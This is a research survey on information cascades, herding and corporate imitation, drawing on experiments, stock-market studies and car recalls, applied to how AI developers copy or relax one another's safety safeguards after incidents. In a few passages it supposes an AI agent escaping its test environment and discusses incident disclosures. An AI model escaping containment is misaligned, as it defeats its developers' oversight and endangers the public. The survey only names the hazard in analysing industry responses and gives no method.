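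A small incentive to match others can have a large effect on learning. Bikhchandani and colleagues also show that if each earlier adopter makes adoption even slightly more attractive, the second person in the simplest model is no longer undecided and always follows the first. Everyone else then follows too, so the whole group acts on the first person's signal alone.

Some safeguards may create the opposite incentive, because users who dislike restrictions move to the few developers without them. If this disadvantage is small and stops growing as more developers adopt the safeguard, cascades remain largely intact. If it keeps growing, people end up alternating between the two options. In one example in the survey, each extra adopter lowers an option's value by a tenth of the benefit of choosing correctly, so even people who are nearly certain which option is right avoid it once it has over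 ten more adopters than the other. An industry of about a dozen developers would rarely reach that point, unless each adoption made a larger difference.

Developers may also think about whom they will influence. Klix models firms that know their own adoption will encourage later firms to adopt. A firm's threshold for adopting rises if successful adoption by rivals reduces its profits, making cascades of adoption less likely, and falls if it increases them. A new production technology normally raises the threshold because it makes rivals stronger. A safeguard that slows its users down could lower the threshold, because a developer that adopts one gains if its rivals follow.

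The loss itself may be shared. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two AI companies, where the more advanced of their systems can cause a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits. If one company pauses while an equally advanced rival races on, the danger keeps growing, so pausing does little good unless both do it. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. When the risk is high, the companies can sustain restraint, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. At middling risk, either outcome is possible, and each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. So here too, a rival's behaviour matters most at middling levels of threat, although neither company is learning about the hazard from the other.

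### Why tightening and relaxing can spread differently

The threshold for keeping a safeguard is lower than the threshold for adopting it, because the developer has already spent the money to build it. Suppose $10 million of the $15 million cost went on building the safeguard and the other $5 million is for keeping it running. With a loss of $100 million, the threshold is 15 per cent for adopting the safeguard and 5 per cent for keeping it. A developer that started at 20 per cent would keep the safeguard after one negative test and drop it after two.

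Competition can cancel this effect. If the main rival drops its safeguard and the developer would lose $30 million of business by keeping its own, the threshold for keeping it rises from 5 to 35 per cent. The developer may then relax its safeguard even though it has learned nothing new about the hazard. Some developers' policies explicitly allow for this. Safeguards that cost a lot to build but little to run should therefore outlast those that drive away customers every month.

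Klix shows that when fear fades and the threshold rises partway through a queue, an early cascade of adoption can break while a cascade of refusals continues. In the $100 million example, a cascade of adoption rests on the equivalent of one positive test. If developers later decide that the loss would be only $50 million, that evidence no longer outweighs a negative test, and they go back to relying on their own evidence. A cascade of refusals rests on two negative tests, so it continues. Rising fear breaks cascades of refusal that began at the higher threshold and leaves cascades of adoption in place.

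Tightening may spread more easily than inaction because developers have more reason to announce a new safeguard than a decision against one. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model by Guarino, Harmgart and Huck in which people see how many others have adopted but not how many have declined, and don't know their own place in the order of decisions. Only cascades of adoption can form, and in a large group one almost always does, whether or not adoption is the right choice. But developers know how long ago an incident happened. If months pass and few rivals have acted, they can infer that the others considered the hazard and decided not to act, which makes a cascade of inaction possible again.

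*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some evidence on how people respond to a rival's caution or risk-taking. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and had a higher immediate payoff, but it increased the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

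Participants chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60. They also imitated their opponents, becoming more likely to choose the unsafe option after an opponent had chosen it and more likely to switch to the safe option after an opponent had chosen that. Participants who had fallen behind tended to take more risks, and those who were ahead tended to take fewer. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these comparisons, and their participants were not running companies. Still, the results suggest that developers may be most likely to copy a rival that relaxes its safety measures when they already think they are losing.

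## Whether people and investors imitate more under threat

Hirshleifer and Teoh illustrate the value of imitation with a friend who comes running round a bend. It may be wise to run too, before seeing the sabre-toothed tiger behind him. The example combines threat and uncertainty, which are easy to confuse. The tiger could do great harm, and the person deciding whether to run hasn't seen what is round the bend. Someone who could see the tiger clearly would face the same threat but would run without copying anyone.

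The claim that threat increases imitation could mean that fear itself makes people conform, that people follow others more when they have more to lose, or that they copy others because bad news leaves them unsure what to do. The most relevant studies test different versions of the claim.

### An imagined break-in

Griskevicius, Goldstein and colleagues (2006), in *Going Along Versus Going Alone*, tested how fear affects imitation. They asked 237 psychology students to rate privately how interesting they found 40 images, mostly abstract designs, on a scale from 1 to 9. Some students then read a story in which they were alone in a house at night and heard an intruder approach the bedroom. Others read about mislaid concert tickets, read a romantic story or read nothing. Each student then joined a computer chat room with three supposed fellow students, whom they expected to meet afterwards. The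 screen showed the other three's invented ratings of one of the images, either 8, 8 and 7 or 2, 2 and 3, before the student rated it.

Students who had read about the intruder moved closer to the group's rating than those who had read about the concert tickets or nothing. This was true of both men and women, whether or not the group liked the image. But the effect was small, with the story accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation in conformity after allowing for the students' private ratings. If the story had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur by chance about three times in a hundred. The story did make people feel threatened. In a separate check, its readers rated their feeling of threat at 5.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.0 for readers of the ticket story.

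The intruder story contained no information about the abstract image and did not change what students stood to lose by misjudging it, so any effect must have come from their state of mind. However, the image also had no correct rating. Psychologists distinguish *informational influence*, in which people follow others who may be right, from *normative influence*, in which they follow others to be liked or to avoid rejection. Griskevicius and colleagues had predicted more conformity because frightened people seek company and avoid standing out. Those are normative reasons, whereas a cascade depends on informational influence alone.

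Their other two experiments suggest that the result may not extend to questions of fact. Both used the romantic story instead of the frightening one and compared matters of taste, such as whether a Mercedes is preferable to a BMW, with matters of fact, such as which of two airlines is more punctual. After the romantic story, men followed a unanimous group less on matters of taste but more on matters of fact. If a motive can have opposite effects on the two kinds of question, fear's effect on image ratings is weak evidence of its effect on safety decisions, which depend on whether a hazard is real.

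### Traders who could lose money

The experiments with coloured balls and urns do have right answers. Alevy, Haigh and List (2006), in *Information Cascades*, ran one with 55 professionals from the trading floor of the Chicago Board of Trade and 54 students at the University of Maryland. They played 15 rounds in groups of five or six. In some groups, professionals earned $4 for each right guess. In others, they started with $25 and lost $4 for each wrong guess. The students played for a quarter of those amounts.

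In both versions, a right guess was worth $4 more than a wrong one, so the cascade model predicts the same behaviour. If people imitated more when facing losses, the reason would have to be psychological.

The table shows how often participants joined a cascade by guessing against their own ball when the earlier guesses outweighed it. In the balanced urns, a ball of either colour indicated the correct urn two times in three. The lopsided urns held six balls of one colour and one of the other, or five and two, so drawing the common colour was very weak evidence of which urn was in use.

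| Participants and urns | Joined a cascade when playing for gains | Joined a cascade when facing losses |
|---|---|---|
| Students, balanced urns | 42 of 46 (91%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| Students, lopsided urns | 64 of 115 (56%) | 35 of 73 (48%) |
| Professionals, balanced urns | 22 of 32 (69%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |
| Professionals, lopsided urns | 34 of 70 (49%) | 32 of 83 (39%) |

Losses did not make people more likely to follow the crowd in any of the four comparisons. If anything, people followed it slightly less, though the difference was not statistically significant. The students' guesses matched the rational choice about 6 percentage points more often when they faced losses than when they played for gains, as if they were taking more care. The professionals' guesses matched it about three-quarters of the time in both versions.

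This is fairly good evidence that describing a decision in terms of losses does not increase imitation, but weaker evidence about threat. Only five students and five professionals faced losses with the balanced urns, and losing $4 of someone else's money is not very frightening. Alevy and colleagues also kept the stakes the same in both versions, so their experiment cannot show whether people imitate more when they have much more to lose.

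### Share prices in a crisis

The stakes are higher in a financial crisis, but researchers cannot see what each investor privately knows, so many look for signs of herding in share prices instead.

They start from the fact that shares differ in how strongly they respond to the market as a whole, which is measured by a share's *beta*. When the market falls by 10 per cent, a share with a beta of 1.5 should fall by about 15 per cent and one with a beta of 0.5 by about 5 per cent. A crash should therefore spread returns out. If investors sell all shares alike because others are selling, the returns should be closer together.

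Christie and Huang (1995), in *Following the Pied Piper*, measured the spread with the standard deviation of individual returns around the market's return:

S = √[ Σ(Rᵢ − Rₘ)² / (N − 1) ]

Here Rᵢ is the return on share i, Rₘ is the market's return and N is the number of shares. The test then estimates

S = a + b₁D + b₂U + error,

where D is 1 in periods when the market falls by an extreme amount and 0 otherwise, and U does the same for extreme rises. Herding should make b₁ and b₂ negative, while ordinary pricing should make them positive. Christie and Huang found no sign of herding in US shares, in either daily or monthly returns. In extreme falls the spread grew by about as much as a standard pricing model predicted.

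Chang, Cheng and Khorana (2000), in *An examination of herd behavior in equity markets*, developed a version that doesn't require anyone to decide which days are extreme. It uses the average distance between each share's return and the market's:

A = (1/N) Σ|Rᵢ − Rₘ|

If each share's return is simply its beta times the market's return, this becomes

A = |Rₘ| × (1/N) Σ|βᵢ − 1|.

The spread then grows in a straight line with the size of the market's movement. With equal numbers of shares at betas of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5, for example, the average distance is 0.35 times the market's movement, or 0.7 percentage points on a 2 per cent day and 3.5 points on a 10 per cent day. If herding on the 10 per cent day pulled every beta halfway towards 1, the distance would be only 1.75 points. To look for this kind of flattening, researchers usually estimate

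A = a + c₁Rₘ + c₂|Rₘ| + c₃Rₘ² + error

and treat a negative c₃ as evidence of herding. Chang and colleagues found none in the United States or Hong Kong, partial evidence in Japan and significant evidence in South Korea and Taiwan. In all five markets, the spread grew faster on rising days than on falling ones, so shares moved more alike in falls than in equally large rises.

Wang and Hudson (2022) showed in *Better Ways to Test for Herding* that the test can miss herding. Real shares respond to news about their own companies as well as to the market. Suppose half of all shares have a beta of 0.5 and half a beta of 1.5, and each also rises or falls by 1 percentage point on its own news. The average distance stays at 1 point until the market moves by more than 2 per cent, because until then the companies' own news has a larger effect than the difference in betas. Beyond 2 per cent, the distance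 rises. The line therefore bends upwards even when nobody is herding, which can hide the downward bend that herding would cause.

Wang and Hudson suggest forcing the fitted curve through zero, which they argue gives less weight to quiet days. Their new tests found herding in many major markets where the standard test found none in the same data. But forcing the curve through zero can create the opposite error, a false sign of herding. With the invented shares above, and market movements spread evenly between 0 and 10 per cent, it gives a negative c₃ although nobody is herding. Wang and Hudson also suggest leaving out the quiet days, which avoids the error in this example.

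The wider literature supports the threat claim more than these early studies do. In Wang and Hudson's summary, most later US studies found herding only in turbulent periods, and European studies found it more likely during the global and eurozone financial crises. Results from studies of the Covid-19 pandemic are mixed. A meta-analysis might help settle this, but a recent one, *Herding behaviour in equity crowdfunding and P2P lending markets* (Tipaldi, Gallucci and Liñares-Zegarra, 2026), covers crowdfunding and lending between individuals, not stock markets under stress.

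Even if returns clearly moved closer together in a crisis, that would not show that investors had copied one another, because they could have reacted separately to the same shock. Hirshleifer and Teoh call this clustering and exclude it from their definition of herding. The dispersion tests cannot directly distinguish clustering from herding.

### When a crisis reduces herding

Hwang and Salmon (2004), in *Market stress and herding*, tried to separate them by measuring the spread of betas instead of the spread of returns. In their model, herding pulls each share's beta towards 1:

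observed beta = true beta − h × (true beta − 1)

There is no herding when h is 0, and every share moves exactly with the market when h is 1. If h is 0.5, true betas of 0.5 and 1.5 would appear as 0.75 and 1.25. True betas should change slowly, so a sudden narrowing in the spread of observed betas suggests that h has risen. Hwang and Salmon re-estimated the betas each month from January 1993 to November 2002 for 500 US and 657 South Korean shares, and allowed for changes in the market's returns and volatility.

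In the United States, herding started to decline about four months before the Asian crisis of 1997. It rose again, then started to fall some months before the Russian crisis of 1998, and that crisis reduced it substantially. In South Korea, herding was high from 1995 to early 1997, before the Asian crisis reached its peak. But herding in the United States grew during the long market decline from late 2000 to the end of 2002, and it rose steadily after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

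A simple link between threat and imitation cannot explain both patterns. Hwang and Salmon suggest that investors herd when they are confident about the market's direction, whether up or down, and go back to judging companies one by one when a sudden shock destroys that confidence. Daxue Wang, in *Herd Behavior Towards the Market Index*, applied a similar method to 21 markets and also found that the turmoil of 1997 and 1998 was a turning point for most of them.

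The strength of this result depends partly on how herding is defined. Betas also moved closer together when markets became more volatile, but Hwang and Salmon treat that as a change in market conditions rather than as herding. They note that it could explain why earlier researchers reported herding in crises. Someone who counted this movement as herding would find more herding under stress. The estimates are also imprecise. US herding differed clearly from its long-run average in only five periods, none of which included the start of either crisis.

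### Uncertainty without fear

There is better evidence that uncertainty increases imitation than that fear does, provided that uncertainty means being unsure while others seem to know more. Reviewing earlier research, Griskevicius and colleagues describe uncertainty as a well-established cause of conformity. They also cite experiments in which caring more about being right increased conformity when the question was ambiguous.

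Economic theory gives uncertainty a similar role, even in a model that leaves out fear. In the simplest cascade model, the hundredth person can follow the crowd on the same terms as the third. In a stock market, buying pushes up the price, which removes the advantage of following earlier buyers. Hwang and Salmon describe a 1998 model by Avery and Zemsky in which this price change prevents cascades altogether, even though traders are unsure what a share is worth. Herding reappears, within limits, if traders are also unsure whether anything has happened to change the share's value. It can become severe, with bubbles and crashes, if they also don't know how well informed the other traders are, because they may then reasonably but mistakenly believe that most of the crowd is well informed and follow it.

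The trading-floor professionals paid attention to how reliable the earlier players were. Alevy and colleagues scored each player on how often their previous guesses had been rational. Professionals were about 5 percentage points more likely to join a cascade for every 10-point increase in the lowest score among the earlier players. Students did not make this distinction, and they tended to join less often when the lowest score was higher.

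The professionals also had good reason to be sceptical of one another. In one version of the game, professionals who guessed third and saw two matching guesses, but held a ball of the other colour, followed the guesses in 7 of 13 cases. Students did so in all 12. Because the professionals who guessed earlier made more mistakes, the probability that their two guesses were right when the third player's ball conflicted with them was only about 51 per cent, hardly better than a coin toss. The figure for the students was 59 per cent.

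Giving everyone weaker evidence did not increase imitation in that experiment. Both groups joined fewer available cascades with the lopsided urns than with the balanced ones, partly because the weight of the evidence was harder to judge. With the lopsided urns, participants joined 128 of 225 possible cascades when simply counting the guesses and balls on each side gave the right answer, but only 37 of 116 when it gave the wrong one.

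This suggests a way to reconcile the case for uncertainty with Hwang and Salmon's result. After a shock, people have a good reason to follow someone who understands it better than they do, as Birch had when Alder's test was more accurate than its own, but they have no reason to follow one another if everyone is equally uncertain.

Evidence from emerging markets is harder to interpret. Chang and colleagues found that in the markets with herding, news about the whole economy affected investors more than news about particular companies. Investors might have reacted this way because they lacked reliable information about individual companies, or because those companies' fortunes depended on the same economy.

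### From traders to AI developers

The break-in experiment is probably most relevant to quick public statements. The leaders who endorsed slower development within hours of one another in September 2026 took a position in front of their peers, as the students did in the chat room. Fear of standing out could have influenced them, although the experiment doesn't show that it did. A new test or access limit takes longer to introduce and involves more people, so the initial alarm has time to fade and staff have time to examine the company's own evidence.

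Experienced managers may share the professionals' resistance to loss framing, but they may lack their ability to choose whom to follow. The professionals learned the right answer after every round and improved with practice. Between the first three rounds and the last three, the rate at which they joined mistaken cascades fell from 13 to 2 per cent, and the rate at which they joined correct ones rose from 24 to 46 per cent. By contrast, a developer seldom learns whether a safeguard prevented an accident or was never needed, so even one that knows a great deal about its rivals may have little evidence about whose safety judgments are best.

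Changing prices discourage herding in stock markets, but safety decisions also lack this check. A safeguard does not become more expensive to build because three rivals have built it, and it may become cheaper if they publish their methods. The original cascade model assumes fixed costs, so in this respect it fits developers better than it fits investors.

Who knows more therefore matters most after a serious incident. A rival with its own logs can check them before following anyone, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic looked for private evidence instead of setting it aside, somewhat like the investors who returned to judging companies one by one.

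The reasoning behind the dispersion tests may also be useful, although there are too few AI developers, about a dozen, to run the tests themselves. Developers differ in their exposure to a hazard, much as shares differ in their betas. A company whose AI agents run for hours with internet access has more reason to worry about an escape than one that mainly offers a chatbot. If each company reacted independently, a more serious incident should widen the differences between their safety measures. If companies with very different exposure adopted equally strict measures, that would be harder to explain without copying, unless a regulator or a shared customer had demanded them.

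## What firms do after a rival's failure

A company has more to manage than a student or a trader does, including routines, a chain of command and outsiders to satisfy. Some researchers who study organisations predict that a company under threat will imitate other companies, while others predict that it will fall back on its own habits.

### Imitation or habit

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations in the same field grow alike partly because they imitate one another. Laws and professional training also make them more alike, but imitation comes from uncertainty. Managers who do not know which methods work can search for an answer themselves or model their organisation on one that seems successful. Imitation takes less effort, and outsiders will probably regard the result as responsible even if it achieves little.

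In their *threat-rigidity* thesis, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) argued that threats push individuals, groups and organisations towards the responses they know best. According to Psych Safety's summary, *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a threat to an organisation's vital interests does this in two ways. It narrows the organisation's attention, so that it takes in less information through fewer channels, and it moves control up the hierarchy into fewer hands.

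If a developer reads that a rival's AI agent has escaped from a test environment, DiMaggio and Powell would expect it to look at what the rival changed and do something similar. Staw and colleagues would instead expect a few senior people to take charge and order more of what the company already does, such as another round of its usual tests.

The threat-rigidity thesis describes pressure to conform within an organisation rather than between organisations. When members blame something outside the organisation for a threat and expect to overcome it, they rally behind their leaders and ignore unusual solutions. When they blame their own organisation's failings, or expect to lose, dissent grows and control loosens. A developer whose own model caused an incident might therefore be more willing to change than its rivals.

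George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2006), in *Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change*, tried to explain when a threatened organisation will follow others. Prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose between risks, holds that people take risks when they face a loss, whereas the threat-rigidity thesis holds that they become cautious. George and colleagues proposed that the two theories describe different threats. In their account, managers who fear losing resources, such as money, are willing to risk departing from what everyone else does. Managers who fear losing control over their own decisions play safe by doing what regulators, professions and the public already accept.

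George and colleagues cite the University of Wisconsin System, which departed from normal budgeting practice and used written narratives to win back funding as the state's contribution shrank. They also cite a group of pharmacists who responded to a challenge to their professional independence by keeping to conduct their profession approved. They took both cases from earlier research to illustrate their argument, so the cases do not test it.

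An AI incident could easily threaten both a developer's resources and its control, because the developer might lose customers and also find regulators telling it how to run its tests. Managers do not always separate the two threats. In earlier studies, their perceptions of the two had correlations of 0.50 to 0.56. George and colleagues expect managers who are unsure which threat they face to respond in both directions, symbolically in one and substantively in the other. For example, a developer might publish a policy much like its rivals' while dealing with the hazard in its own way.

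A threatened company's response also depends on whose habits it falls back on. George and colleagues treat an industry's standard practice as a well-learned response, so in their account rigidity leads to conformity. That is plausible for a safeguard that most developers already have. But a safeguard that one rival introduced last week is not yet a habit elsewhere, so the threat-rigidity thesis doesn't predict that other developers will adopt it quickly.

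Later research gives the thesis some support. *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* (Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber, 2001) found that threats affected organisations' actions as earlier theories predicted, but opportunities did not. *How the Threat of Knowledge Loss Drives Firms' R&D Dynamism* (Asija and Ringov) used a natural experiment to show that the threat of losing knowledge can make a company's research and development more rigid.

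However, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, reviewed more than four decades of this research and concluded that many scholars had used the theory without keeping to its assumptions. They called for clearer work on which threats produce rigidity, and when. Staw and colleagues had themselves thought that a familiar response might be exactly right when conditions change gradually, and dangerous only when change is so radical that past experience no longer applies.

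### What uncertain companies copy

Haunschild and Miner (1997) studied imitation directly, in a setting with no particular threat. *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation* examines how the buyers in 539 corporate acquisitions between 1988 and 1993 chose their investment banks. A buyer might pick a bank that many other companies used (frequency imitation), a bank used by companies with certain features, such as success (trait imitation), or a bank whose earlier clients had done well (outcome imitation). The study measured outcomes by the premium a bank's clients had paid for the companies they bought, and a low premium usually counted as a good result.

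All three kinds of imitation occurred, independently of one another. But buyers learned from other companies' results only when those results were very clear. Some still chose banks associated with high premiums, which Haunschild attributed to the banks being well known and successful (*Corporations Learn from Each Other*, Stanford Graduate School of Business, 1997).

The accounts agree that companies pay more attention to what is common when they are uncertain. Uncertain buyers, for example, relied more on how many other companies used a bank. The accounts differ on how uncertainty affects outcome imitation. Haunschild (1996) reported in a working paper that uncertainty did not strengthen it, while the published version found that it strengthened some forms. The Stanford summary reports that uncertainty, such as difficulty in valuing the company for sale, weakened buyers' ability to learn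 from others' results.

The cascade model predicts something slightly different, because in that model adoptions after the second add no evidence. If companies respond to the number of adopters, they may be mistaking followers' choices for independent judgments. They may also copy for reasons unrelated to learning, such as not wanting to be alone if the choice turns out badly.

This kind of imitation does not always make an industry uniform. If some companies copy the most common choice while others copy a prominent firm that has chosen differently, the differences between the two groups remain. So AI developers may still be copying one another even if their responses do not converge.

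Companies that follow a crowd may also be less committed to their choices. In *Fool's Gold*, Rao, Greve and Davis (2001) studied how Wall Street analysts decide which companies to cover. Analysts often began covering a company after their peers had recently done so. Those who followed their peers tended to overestimate the company's future profits and were later more likely to drop it.

The same might happen with safeguards. A developer that adopts one because several rivals have done so may expect too much from it and then abandon it sooner than a developer that adopted it because of its own tests. But analysts soon find out whether their profit forecasts were right, whereas a developer may wait years for comparable evidence about a safeguard, so it might keep a copied safeguard because nothing has shown that it falls short of expectations.

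Computer security is closer to AI safety because managers in both fields spend money to prevent losses they may never observe. Shao, Siponen and Pahnila, in *To Calculate or To Follow Others*, surveyed security managers at 106 organisations in Finland. Managers who said they set aside their own judgment to follow others tended to report investing more in security, as did managers who faced mandatory requirements.

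The survey cannot show how much security spending came from imitation. Only about a tenth of the 1,042 companies contacted took part, and the data came from managers' reports about themselves. The researchers measured investment by the use of security management standards, which many organisations adopt without looking at any particular rival. Managers' tendency to set aside their own judgment also correlated with facing mandatory requirements, at about 0.54, so some may have disregarded their own views because a rule left them little choice.

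### Waiting for a rival to go first

A company with bad news of its own may follow a rival for a reason other than learning what works. In *Hiding in the Herd*, Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues (2022) analysed 3,117 car recalls announced in the United States between 1966 and 2013, using a statistical model in which one company's recall can temporarily raise the chance of a recall by another. The model placed 73 per cent of the recalls in 266 clusters. On average, a cluster lasted 34 days and contained a leading recall and 7.6 followers. Clusters typically began after 16 days without a recall.

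In one example of the pattern from outside the sample, Ford announced a recall over leaking fuel tank valves on August 21, 2017. Within days, Honda recalled fuel tanks and Chrysler recalled oil hoses, as Roddel (2021) recounts in *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties*.

Carmakers may have a financial reason to delay a recall until a rival announces one. Suppose a company that knows of a defect would lose $50 million in market value if it announced a recall first, but only $30 million if it announced just after a rival. Suppose it also thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a rival will announce one within a fortnight. Waiting would save it 0.4 × $20 million, or $8 million, on average. If leaving the defective cars on the road for another fortnight would cost the company less than that, it does better to wait. Like the adoption threshold, this calculation includes harm to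 customers only to the extent that the company has to pay for it.

The example simplifies a model from which Mukherjee and colleagues derived their predictions. If the penalties stay the same from one period to the next, the company waits when

C < r × (P₁ − P₂).

Here C is the company's cost of delaying for one more period, r is the chance that a rival announces a recall in that period, P₁ is the penalty for going first and P₂ is the penalty for following. Once a rival has announced a recall, the company should announce its own immediately, because the penalty for following grows with time. Chamley and Gale's investors also waited for one another, but they hoped to gain information, whereas the carmaker gains only a smaller penalty.

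Share price movements fit this theory. From the day before an announcement to five days after it, leaders' shares lost an average of 0.89 per cent relative to their expected return, and followers' shares lost 0.22 per cent. The leaders' loss was about four times as large, although the abstract of *Hiding in the Herd* describes it as up to 67 per cent larger. The difference between the two averages is 0.67 percentage points, or about $200 million for a company worth $30 billion, the average in the sample.

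Accounting for other differences between recalls and companies reduces the estimated advantage of following, measured over the same days, to 0.11 to 0.15 percentage points, or $33 million to $45 million for the average company. When Mukherjee and colleagues extended the measurement to 20 days after the announcement, the difference between leaders and followers was no longer statistically significant. A manager who delayed a recall for this reason would be risking customers' safety for a share-price advantage that lasts only a few weeks.

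Some carmakers would have announced recalls close together by chance, since the sample contains one recall every five or six days. In a separate check, Mukherjee and colleagues estimated that for about two weeks after a recall, the daily chance of another was usually 2 to 8 per cent higher than normal. An 8 per cent increase would turn a 10 per cent chance into 10.8 per cent. This effect is much smaller than the one implied by a model in which nearly two-thirds of all recalls are followers, and many recalls in the clusters would probably have happened at about the same time anyway.

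The followers do not seem to have copied the leaders' repairs. At least one follower recalled the same component as the leader in only 81 of the 266 clusters (30 per cent). Brakes are a useful test because they were the most common cause of a recall and accounted for 14 per cent of the followers. Clusters that began with a brake recall had between eight and nine followers on average. If those followers were a random selection, about 70 per cent of these clusters would have at least one follower involving brakes, or somewhat fewer if cluster sizes varied a lot, but only 32 per cent did.

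These mismatched components also make some common shocks less likely as explanations for the clusters. If a faulty part from a shared supplier had caused most of the clusters, several companies should have recalled the same part. But sudden pressure from a regulator on the whole industry could still have led companies to recall different parts within a few weeks.

ExpertFile's *Study of auto recalls shows carmakers delay announcements* (2021) reports that about 31 per cent of Toyota's recalls started a cluster of recalls, compared with 5 to 9 per cent for other companies. George Ball, one of the researchers, attributed this to Toyota's reputation for quality, which makes it a good company to hide behind. But a Toyota recall might also prompt other carmakers to check their own vehicles more carefully, because if even Toyota has missed a defect, they may have missed one too. A general check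 could turn up faults in different parts from the one Toyota recalled.

Leaders may benefit from having followers as well. Each additional recall in a cluster was associated with a loss about 0.07 percentage points smaller for the leader, measured from five days before its announcement to ten days after. But a leader's penalty grew with the time since the previous cluster had ended, so a company has more to lose by being the first to report a problem after a long quiet period.

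Layoffs show a similar pattern. Strategy professor Julian Kolev and a co-researcher studied Fortune 500 companies from 1970 to 2010. Kolev's business school, SMU Cox, reports that when one of the 20 largest companies announced layoffs, others became more likely to do so. The effect was twice as strong within the same industry. Some companies followed within a day, while some clusters of announcements lasted more than two weeks.

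Companies might have cut jobs at the same time because they were reacting to the same economic news, so Kolev and his co-researcher compared listed companies with similar private ones. Private companies face the same economy but have no share price to protect, and their layoffs did not cluster. Listed companies that many analysts covered did not follow others either. Companies were more likely to follow if their chief executive was new or had pay that depended heavily on the share price. These patterns suggest that concern about investors' reactions influenced the timing of layoffs. Kolev argues only that companies might otherwise have spread the layoffs more evenly, not that they dismissed too many people.

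If a carmaker would have recalled its cars next month but does so today because a rival went first, it has copied only the timing, since it would have recalled them anyway. The distinction matters for safety because the carmaker may have already delayed its recall by more than the month it saves, hoping that a rival would go first and give it cover.

### Learning from failure without following

Companies can also respond to failure without becoming more alike. In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) studied organisations that launch rockets into orbit and measured learning by whether their later launches failed less often. The organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and what they learned from failures lasted longer.

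Whether firms become more reliable after a failure is a better measure of safety than whether their responses are similar. Two launch companies could respond to the same failure by redesigning different parts of their rockets, and both could become more reliable. An observer who looked only for matching changes would wrongly conclude that one of them had learned nothing.

A launch shows clearly whether a rocket reached its orbit, but AI developers seldom get such clear evidence of whether a safeguard works. The buyers in Haunschild and Miner's study copied what had worked for others only when the results were very clear, so developers will probably learn little from how well their rivals' safeguards have performed. They can still learn from a rival's account of what went wrong, if it is detailed enough for them to look for the same fault in their own systems.

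### From recalls to AI incidents

Car recalls resemble AI incident disclosures more closely than the other cases. In both, a company may know about a danger before the public does and has some choice over when to reveal it. A developer's share price may not fall as a carmaker's does, but the developer could lose customers or face lawsuits and action from regulators. It may expect a milder reaction if a rival has just reported something similar.

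A recall reveals a problem and begins the repair at the same time, but an AI developer can disclose an incident without changing anything, or add a safeguard without revealing the incident that prompted it. The recall evidence therefore applies more directly to disclosures than to safety responses. When several developers report incidents within weeks of one another, they may have chosen that time because their rivals' reports made it convenient, without copying any of their rivals' safety responses.

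Companies may also have looked for problems because a rival had found some, as Anthropic said it did after OpenAI's disclosure. The sequence of announcements is the same as when a company hides a problem and discloses it later. The implications are opposite, because hiding delays news the company already has, while searching uncovers a problem it might otherwise have missed.

The date a company learned of its problem would help to tell the two apart. If it knew weeks before its rival's announcement and stayed silent, it may have been waiting for cover. If it found out afterwards, the rival's news probably led it to search. When Mukherjee and colleagues did their research, the Food and Drug Administration required companies to report this date for recalls of drugs and medical devices, but the US road safety regulator did not require it from carmakers. Mukherjee and colleagues recommended that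 carmakers report it too and that the regulator publish it. For an AI incident, the equivalent would be a disclosure that gave both the date the incident happened and the date the developer discovered it.

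## Other reasons developers end up with the same safety measures

AI developers share many safety measures that no incident prompted. The clearest example is the *frontier safety framework*, a company's published policy on severe risks. METR's first comparison of these frameworks, in August 2024, covered those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve companies' policies.

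Even without copying, some of this growth could have come from the companies' promise at Seoul, METR's proposal, advice from the same people, or the expectation of the same laws.

### What the twelve policies have in common

All twelve policies describe safeguards for released models, some form of oversight and a procedure for revising the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights, and nine set *capability thresholds*, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protection. Only eight state when the company would stop developing a model, and seven commit the company to tests meant to bring out everything a model can do.

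The elements found in every policy commit a company to fairly little, whereas a rule about stopping development could force it to give up a product. Companies that copied the visible parts of a policy to look responsible would produce this pattern, but so would companies working alone that each promised as little as possible.

The policies also list similar hazards. All but Cohere's mention biological or chemical weapons, all but Naver's mention cyberattacks or malware, and half cover AI that automates AI research. The exceptions suggest that some companies thought about their own products. Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses, lists malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and outputs that lead to illegal discrimination.

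Some of the wording is similar too. Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons refers to people with "basic technical backgrounds", and OpenAI's refers to anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". These phrases are similar enough to suggest a common source, which could be an expert both companies consulted. The companies differ more in the baselines they use to judge how much a model helps. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI, and Meta asks whether an attack would happen without that particular model. xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores.

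### A deadline in February 2025

In February 2025, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first safety frameworks and Google DeepMind published its second, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in London. xAI released a draft the same month, so the timing looks at first like imitation.

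At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the companies promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on February 10, 2025. That deadline explains why they published at about the same time, without any copying in 2025. But some may have signed in Seoul because their rivals were signing, and the commitments already outlined a framework, with risk thresholds and matching safeguards.

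### Being wrong in company

In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein explained reputational herding with a model of managers who want outsiders to think they are capable. Capable managers tend to see the same evidence, while less capable ones see only noise. Outsiders therefore treat agreement as a sign of ability, so a manager may follow a colleague despite having contrary evidence.

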